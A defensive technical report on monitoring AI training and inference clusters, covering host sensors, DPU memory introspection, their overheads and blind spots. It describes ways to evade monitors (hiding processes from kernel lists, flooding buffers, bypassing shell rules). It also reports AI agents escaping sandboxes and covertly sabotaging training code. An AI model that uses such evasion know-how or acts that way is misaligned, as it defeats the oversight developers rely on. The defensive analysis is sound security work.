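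Container escape is most dangerous where customers run their own containers on shared GPUs. A malicious customer who took over a host could read the models and data of everyone else on it. A training cluster with one owner, the kind the Foundation for American Innovation considers, holds no other customers' models or data, so an escape there mostly helps an intruder who has already reached one job to reach others.

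### Attacks in use and flaws that researchers demonstrated

Wiz reported no attack that used the toolkit flaw. The flaw's entry in the public register of vulnerabilities, MITRE's *CVE-2025-23266*, includes an assessment by the US cybersecurity agency CISA that lists exploitation as "none". But CISA made that assessment on 18 July 2025, one day after Wiz published the method, so it provides almost no evidence of what attackers did afterwards.

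Vendors sometimes fail to distinguish attacks that researchers have demonstrated from attacks that criminals have carried out. Boira Cuevas lists both the NVIDIA container escape, which researchers demonstrated, and ShadowRay 2.0, which criminals carried out on companies' clusters, as "notable incidents". A demonstration that an attack works on certain versions is reason enough to patch them, but it isn't evidence that anyone has used the attack.

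Honeypots show that attackers try a technique and what they do next, but not how often it succeeds against a protected cluster. The evidence for the LiteLLM flaw is stronger because CISA added the flaw to its list of known exploited vulnerabilities in June 2026. Sysdig's account for LMDeploy covers a single session from one address.

The public record also overrepresents attacks that are easy to discover. Miners stay for months, use a lot of power and connect to pools that publish rankings. A state that copied a model once and left would be much harder for outside researchers to find. This at least partly explains why mining dominates the evidence, so the evidence doesn't show that weight theft is rare.

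### Stolen weights and poisoned files

In both ShadowRay campaigns, criminals gained access to models. On one compromised machine, Lumelsky and Elbaz found a shared drive with a 240-gigabyte archive of source code, models and datasets. They say attackers could have stolen models from such machines, but don't claim that any did.

Theft of weights should show up as an unusual read of a model file or checkpoint, followed by a large transfer. Host file events and storage logs are best for detecting the read because they identify the account and program. Sensors at the edge of the cluster are better for detecting the transfer. Training clusters hold more copies of the weights because a run keeps writing checkpoints. The transfer is easier to hide on inference clusters, which send out more traffic.

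Theft of the weights may leave no trace on the cluster if it happens elsewhere. RAND's list includes additional, less secure copies of sensitive data, such as a backup or a copy on a researcher's own machine. On the cluster, an attacker could take the weights through a program that already reads them and send them out slowly in small pieces.

A malicious package or model file gets in when a researcher downloads it. Nevo says leading AI developers' codebases can contain up to billions of lines, so nobody can read all the code involved. Installing a Python package can run code, and so can loading some model files. PyTorch, the most common training library, has traditionally saved models in the pickle format, which stores instructions for rebuilding an object. Those instructions can call almost any function, including one that starts a shell.

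Credentials stolen from a cluster can extend an attack to people outside it. In the first ShadowRay campaign, Oligo found exposed keys for Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, that would have let a thief replace a company's models with altered ones. Anyone who downloaded the altered models would have trusted them because they came under the company's name.

The usual sign is a Python process that starts a shell, reads credentials or contacts an unfamiliar address soon after loading something new. A host sensor is best placed to catch this because it can link these events to one process. The threat is greater on training clusters, where researchers' own scripts also start shells and download files, whereas an inference cluster should receive new files only with a release.

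Malicious code that acts only inside the Python process, for instance by altering training examples in memory, would create no process or network event. An implant in the firmware of a GPU or network card would be even harder to find, because it runs outside the operating system that the host sensor monitors. The Foundation for American Innovation says that buyers have little leverage over firmware because only a few companies make the specialised hardware.

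### Attackers who start inside

RAND's list includes bribes, extortion and placing a candidate in a job, so a saboteur may be an employee who was loyal when hired. Crude sabotage, such as deleting checkpoints or cancelling jobs, is easy to record because the control plane and storage logs show which account did it. These actions should trigger an alarm if the account has no role in the run.

A careful saboteur would change a training setting or add a few harmful examples to the data, then submit the job in the usual way. The scheduler would record an approved job, and the hosts would run the expected program at the expected load. The history of changes to the code and data is therefore a better place to look than any sensor, though even there the change might look like an honest mistake. The threat is mainly to training, because a fault introduced there can pass into every later copy of the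 model. An insider on an inference cluster could still swap the weights or settings that a server loads, but the operator can check those against the approved release.

An AI system can also start inside the developer's infrastructure. Developers train agents by having a model attempt tasks and rewarding success, and when the tasks involve tools, software must run the model's commands. *Let It Flow* (2025) describes a training framework, ROLL, that opens many task environments at once, and a second component, ROCK, that runs each of them in a sandbox, a restricted space meant to contain whatever the model does. A model in training therefore already has permission to run code on the developer's infrastructure, which a human intruder would have to steal.

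A model may try to leave its sandbox, use GPUs outside its task or reach the internet, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026 when they broke into Hugging Face. To do so, it has to act through processes and connections, which sensors outside the sandbox can record much as they would record a person's. Network records are probably the most useful, because a sandbox should need to connect to only a few destinations, while the commands run in it may vary widely from task to task.

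An AI agent could sabotage its work without leaving a useful trace, as a careful human could. For example, an agent whose job is to write training code could add a subtle flaw, and the sensors would record only an approved program editing a file it is allowed to edit. This threat is greatest on clusters that train agents or let them do research. It is much smaller on a model server without tools, where the model can only produce text.

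### Attacks that leave the infrastructure looking normal

A jailbreak is a request worded to get an answer that the model should refuse. The server handles it like any other request, without starting a new program or opening an unusual connection, and the GPUs do the same kind of arithmetic as they would for a harmless answer. Process, file and GPU records therefore can't be expected to show a jailbreak.

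The same is true of copying a model by querying it. In distillation, someone sends a model many questions and trains a second model on the answers. RAND's list includes this and model extraction, which means working out a model's contents or behaviour from its replies. In both cases, the attacker never touches the weight file. The gateway can count requests from each account, but an attacker who uses many accounts may look like a group of busy customers. Detecting either attack requires examining the questions and answers.

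Workload monitoring covers malicious prompts when they make an agent run a command. Attackers sent such prompts to agent software on Wiz's honeypots, then waited for the machine to look up an internet address they controlled, which showed that the agent had run their command. Successful sessions ended with a cryptocurrency miner. Wiz had recorded which process started which, but not the prompts, so it could only reconstruct their likely wording.

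## What can sensors on the host see, and what do they cost?

A Linux program must make a system call, a request to the kernel, to open a file, start another program or connect to another machine. Intruders' programs must do the same, so sensors on Linux hosts collect most of their evidence from system calls. These sensors miss whatever a program does without a system call, which on a GPU cluster includes nearly all the arithmetic and most of the network traffic.

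### From a system call to an alert

Falco is an open-source sensor that began at Sysdig. If an attacker makes a model server start a shell, Falco handles the event roughly like this:

1. The server's process copies itself, and the copy makes the system call execve, which loads the shell in its place.
2. Falco has attached an eBPF program to the points in the kernel where system calls begin and end. The program runs at both points and writes a record. The format in Falco's *Kernel Events* includes the time in nanoseconds, the number of the thread that made the call, the type of event and its parameters, such as the shell's path and arguments.
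3. The record goes into a fixed-size buffer that the kernel shares with Falco's main program. Usually each CPU (one of the host's ordinary processor cores) has its own buffer.
4. The main program reads the record and adds context. It keeps a table of running processes, built from earlier events, so it can look up the shell's parent. It also looks up the container and, on Kubernetes, the pod, which is the unit in which Kubernetes runs containers.
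5. The main program tests the record against its rules and raises an alert if one matches.

An analyst also needs to know which job the process belonged to. On Kubernetes, the pod's name and labels usually identify it. On Slurm, the job number typically appears in the name of the control group, the kernel feature that limits a job's share of the machine. Cisco's build gets the pod, namespace and host names from the Kubernetes API instead of from the program itself, which makes it harder for an intruder to pass off a process as someone else's.

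Tetragon, the sensor in Cisco's build, does more of this work inside the kernel, where it filters events and can kill a process before any record reaches an ordinary program. By default, it records only the start and end of each process, and operators write policies to also record files, connections or other kernel activity.

Falco's maintainers are wary of filtering in the kernel. The application waits while the kernel code runs, so complicated filtering can slow it down. The kernel code also has only the raw parameters of one system call and can't easily relate them to other events. Code in user space reacts more slowly but has more context.

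One of Cisco's sample policies kills any process in a chosen namespace that reads the system's password file or the token a pod uses to identify itself to Kubernetes. Changing one word in the policy makes it record the read instead of killing the process. Recording is the safer way to start, because many legitimate programs read their own token.

### One rule, worked through

Falco's *Rules Examples* contains two rules that together cover most of an attack on a model server. One flags bash, a common shell, when it starts in a container under a parent other than bash or Docker. The other flags a database that connects to an unexpected port. A combined rule for a model server could look like this:

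```
WHEN a process starts:
    IF its container belongs to the model server
    AND its program is bash, sh, dash or zsh
    AND its parent is the model server:
        mark the process
        raise a WARNING with user, container, parent and command

WHEN a process opens a connection:
    IF the process or any of its ancestors has a mark
    AND the destination is not on this server's approved list:
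        raise a CRITICAL alert with the address and port as well
```

If an attacker's request makes the model server start a shell (sh), the first half of the rule matches, and the sensor marks the shell and raises a warning. The shell then starts curl, a standard download program, which connects to an outside address on port 443. The second half matches because curl's parent is marked, even though neither curl nor port 443 is suspicious by itself. The server's ordinary answers don't trigger the rule because they travel over connections that the users' side opened.

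A carelessly written rule is easy to evade. Falco's example checks only for the name bash, so sh or a renamed copy of bash would get past it. An attacker can also make the server's own Python process open the connection, which leaves no shell for the rule to detect. A separate rule could flag any unapproved connection from the server, but it would raise more false alarms.

Harmless activity can also trigger the rule. Some model servers compile GPU code when they start and may call the compiler through a shell. An operator would need an exception for that exact command and an exact list of approved destinations. In describing a rule that restricts remote logins to approved machines, Falco's *Default Rules* warns that operators must study their own network first and that connection rules can be noisy.

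Fixed lists also go out of date. Cisco's sample rule for cryptocurrency mining fires when a program with a known miner's name connects to one of seven ports that mining pools commonly use. The miners in the second ShadowRay campaign connected on port 443, which isn't among the seven, so this rule would have missed them.

### What Cisco's build shows about detection

One of Cisco's two clusters sent 130,000 to 160,000 events a day, about 20,000 of them from a single policy that watches file operations. Tetragon ran only on two of that cluster's five hosts, the workers. If nearly all the events came from those two, scaling by host would give 72 to 88 million events a day for the 1,100 hosts in the running example. That is more than double the estimate based on all five hosts, but still only about 1,000 events a second.

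The restriction to worker hosts apparently left the three control-plane hosts in each cluster without a process sensor, although an intruder could do the most damage there. Cisco's engineers had the API server's audit log, but it doesn't record programs that someone starts directly on those hosts.

The engineers switched on 11 ready-made detections, and eight produced results. The most frequent results included shells starting, programs starting unusually late in a container's life, and requests to the cloud metadata service. Each result adds points to the score of a user, host or other source, and an analyst gets an alert only when that score passes a threshold. In Cisco's example, a user gets 10 points for logging in from a new country or region, 25 for reading a secret, 30 for three blocked prompts and 50 for fetching an abnormal number of database records, for a total of 115 against a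 threshold of 100.

This kind of scoring considerably reduces the number of alerts. It is suited to catching an intruder who leaves several small traces, but a thief who copies the weights in one step might never reach the threshold unless the rule for that step has a very high score.

The build is good evidence that records can travel from the kernel to an analyst's screen on a working inference system, but it gives little evidence of how well the rules detect attacks. Cisco reports neither the share of attacks the rules caught nor a false alarm rate. People setting up a lab often open shells, so many of the results were probably harmless, but the engineers left most of the queue unreviewed and opened only three investigations. They had also not yet run the tests in which a pod tries a forbidden connection. They had demonstrated killing a process from the kernel but had not yet collected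 formal evidence for it.

Some of the most useful findings are about monitoring gaps that analysts may not notice. The analysis system couldn't absorb all the logs, so the engineers deliberately exported none of the second cluster's process events to it. They also warn that a search will run without errors but find nothing if its account lacks permission to read the right store of events. To an analyst, either gap looks the same as an absence of attacks. The Falco project offers a tool that performs suspicious but harmless actions, and running something similar on every type of host is an easy way to find such gaps.

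### Traffic and arithmetic that bypass the kernel

Remote direct memory access (RDMA) is the biggest gap in what a host sensor records about the network. To set it up, a program makes system calls to open the network card's device file, register areas of memory with the card and exchange connection details with the other machine. The program then writes transfer orders into memory that the card reads directly, and the card moves the data without a system call for each transfer.

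The sensor can therefore record that a process prepared to use RDMA, but not how much it sent or when. In the example cluster, about 8,000 training processes make the same preparations when the job starts. A sensible rule would flag any other program that opens the RDMA device, or any process that opens it hours into the run. Cisco's build left its GPU-to-GPU network unused, so it provides no evidence of whether this rule works.

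A process makes system calls to open the GPU and reserve memory, but it queues most of its work through memory shared with the device. The kernel has no record of what the GPU calculates. If an attacker ran cryptocurrency-mining code inside an approved training process, its system calls could look much like those of training. The GPU's power and utilisation counters provide separate evidence.

Sensors have similar but smaller gaps in what they see of file access. A program can map a model file into its memory and read it there without a system call for each read. Linux's io_uring facility also lets a program queue file and network operations in shared memory, so a sensor that hooks only system calls may miss the individual operations. Hooks deeper in the kernel detect these operations more reliably. Cisco's sample policy for credentials attaches to the function that checks permission before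 a file read, and that function should also run for reads queued through io_uring.

Xu, Xie and Chen (2025), in *eACGM*, moved the hooks up into the software that drives the GPUs. Their tool uses eBPF to attach probes to functions in an application's libraries, without any change to the application. It records four kinds of call:

- memory reservations and the launch of GPU programs through CUDA, NVIDIA's software for running code on its GPUs;
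- function calls in Python;
- operations in PyTorch, such as a matrix multiplication, which the researchers located by reverse engineering because the compiled library obscures their names;
- calls to NCCL, NVIDIA's library for exchanging data between GPUs, including each message's size and how long it took.

The tool also collects each process's GPU memory and utilisation from NVIDIA's management library. It then fits a Gaussian mixture model to recent measurements, such as those from the past hour. This statistical model sorts measurements into groups, each with its own average and spread. For a new measurement x, the tool finds the best-fitting group k and raises an alarm if x's probability density within that group, p(x | k), is below a chosen threshold.

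Xu and colleagues tested this while training GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on two hosts with six GPUs each. They injected performance faults: artificial delays in PyTorch operations, GPU timeouts and memory errors, several processes competing for one GPU, and slow or lossy network links. Accuracy was 74% to 76% for delays in the three software layers, 65% for competition for a GPU, and 85% for network faults.

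These results are weaker than they look. The data contained about five normal samples for every faulty one, so a detector that always answered "normal" would be right about 83% of the time. Only the result for network faults is better than that, and only slightly. Xu and colleagues report no false alarm rate, and they didn't test attacks, which can be harder to detect than faults because attackers can adapt. If the detector bases its model of normal behavior on the past hour, a cryptominer that has already run for an hour becomes part of that model.

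The probes themselves could still help a security team, because the NCCL records give the size and timing of RDMA exchanges, which system calls don't show. But each probe attaches to one library file, and containers often include their own copies of PyTorch and NCCL, so the sensor has to find every copy. An attacker can also bring another copy or use RDMA without NCCL.

### Processor time and dropped events

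In a sample log that Falco's maintainers published from one machine with 96 CPUs, the eBPF program took an average of 194 nanoseconds at the start of each system call and 205 at the end, or about 0.4 microseconds per call. It ran on every call, including the many that no rule needed. There were 934 billion calls in the log but 48.5 billion events, or one event for every 19 calls.

At the time of the log, the machine produced about 93,000 events a second. If that rate was typical of the whole period, the eBPF program used about 0.7 of one CPU. According to Falco's *Performance*, the busiest part of the main program runs on a single thread, so it shouldn't need more than one further CPU. Together they would use less than 2% of the machine's CPU capacity. These figures come from a sample log in the documentation rather than a benchmark, and CPU use rises with the number of system calls that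 applications make. On a training host, the helpers that load data would probably make most of those calls.

If events arrive faster than the single thread can read them, the buffers fill up and the kernel discards new records. The sample machine produced about 970 events a second per CPU and lost none. The maintainers have heard from users that rates below 1,000 per CPU are usually fine and that rates above 3,000 are harder to handle, though they advise treating these numbers with caution. One user's machine, with 128 CPUs, reached more than 164,000 per CPU, and the maintainers were still looking for a solution.

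The maintainers suggest accepting a loss of 1% to 2% of events on the busiest hosts. That may be tolerable for performance statistics, but a single lost event can defeat a security rule. If the record of the shell's start is missing, the sensor never marks the shell, and the later connection looks ordinary. An intruder might also make millions of harmless system calls to fill the buffers. Falco checks for losses every second and can ignore them, log them, raise an alert or shut itself down. An alert is the best choice for most clusters, since shutting down would stop Falco from detecting the intruder.

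Operators can reduce the load by recording fewer kinds of system call. Falco ignores some very frequent ones by default, including write, so it can show that tar opened a checkpoint but not how many bytes tar wrote to the archive.

Host sensors also take work to maintain. The kernel part of Falco 0.43.0 doesn't work with the main program of Falco 0.44.0, so an operator who upgrades has to replace both. Upgrading 1,000 hosts this way in the middle of a training run takes planning.

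### Rare pauses in a synchronised run

The share of CPU time a sensor uses is a misleading measure of how much it slows a training job. The hosts work in step, so each step takes as long as the slowest host. Suppose that in any one step, a sensor has a 0.1% chance of delaying the training process on any one host by 50 milliseconds, perhaps because the sensor's main program takes over a CPU that the training process needs.

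If a sensor pauses a host for 50 milliseconds in one of every 1,000 steps, the average delay for a single host is 0.05 milliseconds a step, which nobody would notice. With 1,000 hosts pausing independently, the chance that none of them pauses in a given step is 0.999^1,000, or about 37%. In the other 63% of steps, at least one host pauses and the others wait for it, so the average delay is 63% of 50 milliseconds, or about 32 milliseconds a step.

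| Hosts working in step | Steps in which some host pauses | Average delay per step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.05 ms |
| 2 | 0.2% | 0.1 ms |
| 10 | 1% | 0.5 ms |
| 100 | 9.5% | 4.8 ms |
| 1,000 | 63% | 32 ms |

If each step takes five seconds, the delay is 0.6%, equivalent to losing about 50 of the cluster's 8,000 GPUs. With one-second steps, it is about 3%, or 250 GPUs. At five seconds a step, the assumed pause rate is only one per host every 83 minutes, about as often as an hourly housekeeping task runs. To bring the average delay down to 1 millisecond, each host could pause only once in about 50,000 steps, or once every three days at the same step time.

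The 0.1% and the 50 milliseconds are assumptions, and the calculation may be too pessimistic. The host often queues GPU work in advance, so the GPUs might stay busy through a short pause. The calculation also assumes that hosts pause independently. If every sensor did its housekeeping at the same moment, all 1,000 pauses would overlap and the average delay would fall to 0.05 milliseconds. Operators could try scheduling the housekeeping for when the run stops anyway, such as while it writes a checkpoint.

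The measured overheads are much smaller than the assumed pause. At Falco's 0.4 microseconds per call, a process would have to make 125,000 system calls in one step to be delayed by 50 milliseconds. A process that made 10,000 would be delayed by 4 milliseconds, and this delay wouldn't grow with the number of hosts if they all made about the same number of calls. So the eBPF program's routine work is unlikely to slow a training run much. Any serious slowdown would more likely come from rare, long interruptions, which are hard to see in an average.

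None of the published tests rules these out. Xu and colleagues say their tool's overhead is low but give no figure, and on their two hosts the assumed pauses would have added only a tenth of a millisecond per step. Cisco's engineers did no load testing. Before installing a sensor on a large cluster, a developer should run the same job with and without it, on as many hosts as possible, and compare the slowest steps as well as the average. Reserving a CPU for the sensor should help, and moving the monitoring to a DPU would take most of the work off the host's CPUs.

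In an inference cluster, a pause on one host delays only the requests on that host, unless a model is so large that several hosts must run it together. An operator can therefore use more detailed recording in inference clusters than in training clusters.

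## Can a monitor outside the host still see when the host is compromised?

An intruder who controls a host's kernel can stop the sensors on that host or falsify their reports. The eBPF sensors get their records from the kernel, so the intruder can stop the sensor's main program, detach its kernel code or change the records before they leave the host. A sensor that keeps sending normal-looking records is much worse than one that stops sending, which is easy to notice from the central server.

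A rootkit is malicious software that alters the kernel to hide an intruder's activity. *Remote Direct Memory Introspection* (Liu, Xing and colleagues, 2023) describes a common way to do this. Linux tools such as ps list the running programs by reading a virtual folder called /proc. The kernel keeps pointers to the functions that handle those reads, and a rootkit can replace one of those pointers with the address of its own function, which leaves the intruder's program off the list.

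A monitor outside the host keeps running after an intruder takes control of the host's kernel, and the intruder can't edit the monitor's logs. But the monitor gets most of its information about the host by reading the host's memory, which the intruder can change.

### A separate computer on the network card

A DPU is a good place for such a monitor because it plugs into the host but has its own processors and operating system. In the "zero trust" arrangement NVIDIA describes for its BlueField DPUs, the DPU appears to the host only as a standard network card, and the host cannot access the software that manages it. Administrators reach the card through its own management controller, over a separate network.

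Like many devices, a DPU can read the host's memory through direct memory access (DMA), without involving the host's processors. Inspecting a computer's memory to work out what it is doing is called memory introspection. Cloud providers have traditionally done this from the hypervisor, the software that runs virtual machines. Training hosts often run without a hypervisor, so the DPU provides a way to inspect memory from outside the host that they would otherwise lack.

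Liu and colleagues built a system that reads memory through an ordinary RDMA network card, under the direction of a programmable switch. Their method for listing processes is much the same wherever the reader sits:

1. The monitor looks up the address of init_task, the kernel's record of its first process. This address depends on the kernel version and on a random offset that Linux usually chooses at boot.
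2. It converts that virtual address into a physical one. For most kernel records this only means subtracting a constant.
3. It reads the process number, which is always the same distance from the start of the record.
4. It reads a pointer to the next process. The pointer leads to a field partway through the next record, so the monitor subtracts the field's offset to find where that record begins.
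5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 until the chain returns to init_task.

Each process also has a pointer to a record of its user, where user number 0 means root. If a researcher's shell had user number 1005 a minute ago and has 0 now, someone may have raised its privileges. The monitor finds network connections by following the process's table of open files to any sockets, whose records hold the addresses and ports at both ends.

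### What the monitor can misread or miss

The same eight bytes of memory could be a pointer, a counter or part of a file name. Researchers use the term "semantic gap" for the difference between these raw bytes and useful information about the host. The monitor bridges this gap with a symbol file, which shows where each kernel version stores its records and fields. After a kernel update, an old symbol file can point to the wrong bytes.

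An external monitor can also misread memory that changes during the read. A hypervisor can avoid this by pausing the virtual machine, but *A Survey of Stealth Malware* (2016) notes that Copilot, an early monitor on a separate card, read memory over DMA without synchronising with the kernel's writes. If a process ends just after such a monitor copies the pointer to its record, the kernel may reuse that memory, and the monitor would then read unrelated data as a process record. Repeating any unexpected read before raising an alarm helps guard against this error.

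It also detects only what is present during a scan. If scans start every T seconds and a process lasts d seconds, the chance of a scan catching it is d/T, or 100% if d is longer than T. The table assumes that scans are instantaneous and that the process starts at a random time.

| Process | Scan every 0.1 seconds | Every second | Every 10 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short command, 50 milliseconds | 50% | 5% | 0.5% |
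| Download, 2 seconds | 100% | 100% | 20% |
| Cryptocurrency miner, 1 hour | 100% | 100% | 100% |

An external monitor that scans once a second would probably miss the brief Python command that printed a gateway's master key on Wiz's honeypots. A host sensor would catch it unless the intruder had already disabled the sensor. Their weaknesses are roughly opposite, which is a good reason to run both.

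Some information also takes longer to collect. In *Runtime Memory Introspection for Behavioral System Monitoring Using DPUs*, Albanna, Choueiri and colleagues tried DOCA App Shield, NVIDIA's library for reading host memory from a BlueField card. They could list processes and kernel modules often, but listing open files and loaded libraries meant checking each process in turn, which they judged too slow for continuous monitoring. They ran the slow queries in the background so that the fast ones could continue. They had not yet tested the system on real malware.

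### DOCA Argus

Argus, the NVIDIA service that profiles containers and reports reverse shells, is the main commercial example of this kind of monitor. According to NVIDIA's *DOCA Argus Service Guide*, one BlueField card can monitor an entire host, so the training cluster in the running example would need at least 1,000 cards.

Argus reads host memory, a map of that memory, the symbol file for the host's kernel and, optionally, a list of fingerprints of approved programs and libraries. It decodes the memory into processes, threads, open files, memory areas and TCP connections, then filters them. It reports changes, such as a new process, as events and anything that needs investigation as an alert. It can send both to a SIEM as structured text.

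Several of its alerts match attacks on AI clusters:

| Alert | Severity | What triggers it |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign binary executed | High | A program that isn't in the container's original image, or differs from it |
| Foreign library loaded | High | The same test for a library |
| Reverse shell detected | High | A process whose input comes from a remote connection |
| Process hidden | High | A process in a hidden state |
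| Executable permissions added | Medium | An area of memory that becomes able to run code |
| Excessive data on a TCP connection | Low | More bytes in or out than a set threshold |

The foreign library alert compares libraries with a container's image. It could catch the NVIDIA container escape if Argus applied the test to the toolkit's setup program, but that program runs on the host. The reverse shell alert should work even if an attacker encrypts the traffic, because it depends on how the process is connected. An attacker could probably evade it by routing the shell through a second program that holds the connection.

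The two alerts for foreign code suit a model server better than a training cluster, where any package that researchers install after their containers start could trigger them. A malicious Python script might not trigger either alert, because the approved Python interpreter runs it. Argus also has an alert for approved programs that start with unexpected arguments, but a malicious script could evade it by replacing an approved script of the same name.

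The guide describes less evidence for detecting weight theft. The attributes it lists for an open file include the process and a handle number but no file path. If an intruder archived a checkpoint with tar, the command's arguments would still give the path, but a custom program might leave only an open file with no path and a large transfer. NVIDIA went further in 2026, saying that Argus tracks which process accesses which file. The guide mentions only TCP connections, so an RDMA transfer between hosts would apparently not appear, even if it went through the same card.

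The range of systems Argus supports has grown quickly. The guide covers version 3.1.0 of DOCA, BlueField's software platform, and limits Argus to Linux hosts with x86 processors, with tests only on the KVM hypervisor. NVIDIA's *Changes and New Features* lists support for the Hyper-V and VMware ESXi hypervisors as new in version 3.2.0, along with trial support for Arm hosts built on NVIDIA's Grace processor. By mid-2026 NVIDIA listed both x86 and Arm, with Arm no longer marked as a trial.

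An operator also needs to watch Argus itself. If Argus can't find a symbol file that matches the host's kernel, it can't interpret the host's memory. It also has configurable limits on how many processes, threads and open files it follows, and an intruder might start thousands of idle processes to reach those limits. Argus reports both conditions as system messages, so a security team that forwards only alerts could easily overlook them.

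### What does "only from kernel structures" mean?

The guide and NVIDIA's *DOCA Argus*, a product page updated in July 2026, both say that Argus doesn't violate privacy because it extracts information only from kernel structures. If that is accurate, Argus doesn't read prompts, answers or model weights from a program's own memory, so it would miss an attack that stays inside the model server's process.

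The statement can't be exact, though. Argus reports each process's command-line arguments, which Linux keeps in the process's own memory; the kernel's record holds only a pointer to them. It also reports fingerprints of programs, which are computed from the programs' contents. "Mostly from kernel structures" would be more accurate. The exceptions matter because people sometimes put passwords in command-line arguments.

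NVIDIA's description of what Argus reads is a promise about the software that the hardware does not enforce. The guide requires Argus to run with full privileges on the card so that it can read all of the host's memory. A customer who rents a host has to trust whoever controls the card to read no more than NVIDIA describes.

### Trend's AI Factory EDR

In October 2025, the security vendor Trend Micro described AI Factory EDR, a product that puts Trend's endpoint sensor on the BlueField card alongside Argus. Argus reads the host's memory and passes its records to the sensor, which compares them with Trend's information about known attacks. Analysts see the results in the same console as those from Trend's other products.

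This addition is useful because Argus may detect that a process has connected to an address but lack the data to show that criminals have used that address in other attacks. But if Argus misses a short-lived process, Trend's sensor has no record of it to analyse.

Trend says the product can find reverse shells, stolen credentials and "malicious model payloads". Finding reverse shells is plausible, since Argus already has an alert for them. Finding malicious payloads is harder to reconcile with Trend's assurance that Argus never takes information from user data, because the malicious instructions in a model file are user data. Trend might recognise a known bad file by its fingerprint, or notice a shell that the file starts, but it would probably miss a new malicious file that did nothing unusual. Trend gives no detection or false alarm rates.

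### "Zero overhead" and "1,000x faster"

When NVIDIA launched Argus in spring 2025, it claimed detection "up to 1,000x faster than existing agentless solutions". A year later it compared Argus with "software-only agentless approaches". "Agentless" here means without a sensor on the host, so neither comparison includes conventional EDR. NVIDIA names no competing product and gives no test method or detection times.

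"A thousand times faster" is almost meaningless without a baseline. Some agentless products periodically copy a machine's disk and scan the copy. If the baseline is an hourly scan, a thousand times faster would be 3.6 seconds; if it is a daily scan, it would be about 86 seconds. Either would be slower than a host sensor, which can report a new process in well under a second.

No independent test of Argus's speed appears to be public. The nearest published measurement is in *BlueGuard* (Orenbach, Ailabouni et al., 2025), which describes a research system that reads host memory from a BlueField-2 card. The system detected changes 4.3 times faster than earlier work, partly by focusing on what had changed since its last check. Eight of the paper's nine authors were at NVIDIA. The result supports the general method, but it concerns a different system and comparison.

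"Zero overhead" is closer to the truth. Argus does its analysis on the card, so it doesn't take processor time from a training job and shouldn't cause the rare pauses that can hold up 1,000 synchronised hosts. It does read from memory that the job is also using. If Argus read 10 kilobytes about each of a host's 1,000 processes ten times a second, it would read 100 megabytes a second. A large server's memory can supply hundreds of gigabytes a second, so the load would be under 0.1%. Fingerprinting large programs would add to this. The greater burdens are buying and maintaining the cards, and losing whatever processing power Argus takes from their other jobs.

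NVIDIA's launch post also says that Argus reports "only real, validated threats" and eliminates false positives. This isn't credible as a general claim, because one Argus alert fires when a connection lasts longer than a set time, and harmless programs keep connections open for days.

### Hiding from the card

An intruder who controls the kernel can change the records that the card reads. The simplest method is to remove a process from the chain that starts at init_task by making the process's neighbours point past it. The process keeps running because the scheduler, which shares out processor time, uses different records.

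Monitors can compare records that should match. A process that the scheduler runs but the main process list omits has probably been hidden. Argus's hidden-process alert may use this kind of comparison, but NVIDIA doesn't explain how it works. Liu and colleagues also check that the kernel's function pointers point to addresses inside the kernel's own code. The replaced /proc function would fail this check because the rootkit's code is elsewhere in memory.

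These checks make hiding harder but not impossible. An intruder could run code inside an existing kernel task without creating a new process, or leave a clean copy of a table where the monitor looks while the kernel uses another. Liu and colleagues assume that the host started with an uncompromised kernel and was attacked later. If the kernel was malicious from the start, the monitor may take its first measurements from falsified records.

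The host also has some control over whether the card can read its memory. The input-output memory management unit (IOMMU) is hardware that restricts which parts of memory each device can reach. NVIDIA's *DOCA Argus Service* states that on a bare-metal host, administrators must disable it or set it to let devices through. The host's kernel applies this setting, so an intruder who controls the kernel might be able to cut off the card's view. That is hard to reconcile with NVIDIA's claim that attackers can't tamper with or bypass security policies on BlueField.

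The intruder couldn't easily do this unnoticed, because the card would start to record failed reads and could report them over its own network. Operators should therefore treat a loss of visibility as an alarm. But relaxing the IOMMU also gives every other device in the host wider access to memory, including any device with an implant in its firmware.

### Who watches the card?

A BlueField card runs Linux and can have bugs like any other computer. Someone who took over the card could interfere with the host's network traffic and read its memory, including any keys or model weights there. NVIDIA's deployment guide also requires all cards under one management system to use the same root password for their management controllers, so one leaked password could expose 1,000 cards in the example cluster.

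The usual reply is that a network card is easier to defend than a host, because researchers don't log in to it, customers don't run containers on it, and it needs few programs. An intruder on the host would have to attack the card through its narrow interface. This is a strong argument for a separate card, but it holds only if the card stays simple, and vendors now want to run firewalls, storage controls, Argus and third-party EDR on it.

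### When the memory is encrypted

Confidential computing protects a virtual machine from the people who own the hardware. The processor encrypts the virtual machine's memory and stops the hypervisor from reading it. A model developer might use this protection to run a valuable model in a cloud it doesn't fully trust. But a DPU outside the virtual machine couldn't inspect the virtual machine's memory either, because its reads would fail or return encrypted data.

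Encryption doesn't stop attackers from breaking into a confidential virtual machine through its software. *RealmEye* (Qu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) points out that such a machine still runs a full operating system and network services. An attacker who exploited one of them could install a rootkit and steal the weights, and the hardware would hide the theft from outside monitors.

Researchers have tried moving the monitor inside the protected boundary. Qu and colleagues describe an earlier system, 00SEVen, which uses a feature of AMD processors to run a monitor inside the virtual machine at a higher privilege than its kernel. Arm's equivalent technology has no such privilege levels, so RealmEye places the monitor in the trusted firmware that manages confidential machines. From there it can pause the machine, read its memory and send encrypted results to the owner. It can also schedule its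 own scans, because a malicious hypervisor that saw a scan request could signal the rootkit to restore a clean kernel until the scan was over.

RealmEye found hidden processes and altered system calls from Diamorphine, a real rootkit. But the researchers ran it on Arm's software simulator, so the test gives little idea of its speed on real hardware, and detecting a single well-known rootkit is an easy test. An operator would also need modified firmware on every host. For now, operators have to choose between confidential computing and inspection by a DPU. A developer that owns its training cluster can more easily choose inspection, while one renting inference hosts has more reason to want confidential computing.

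### Attestation

Attestation is signed proof of which software a machine loaded. It lets an owner check a confidential machine without reading its memory. It starts at boot, when each piece of software calculates a fingerprint, or hash, of the next piece before running it. Protected hardware combines the fingerprints in a register R, using a hash function H:

R_new = H(R_old ‖ H(next component))

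The symbol ‖ means that one value follows the other. Software can add to the register but can't set it to a chosen value, so a malicious kernel can't erase the record of its own loading. To check the machine, the owner sends it a random number, which stops an attacker from replaying an old answer. The hardware signs that number together with the register's contents, using a key that software can't extract. The owner verifies the signature, compares the register with the value for approved software, and only then sends the key that decrypts the model's weights.

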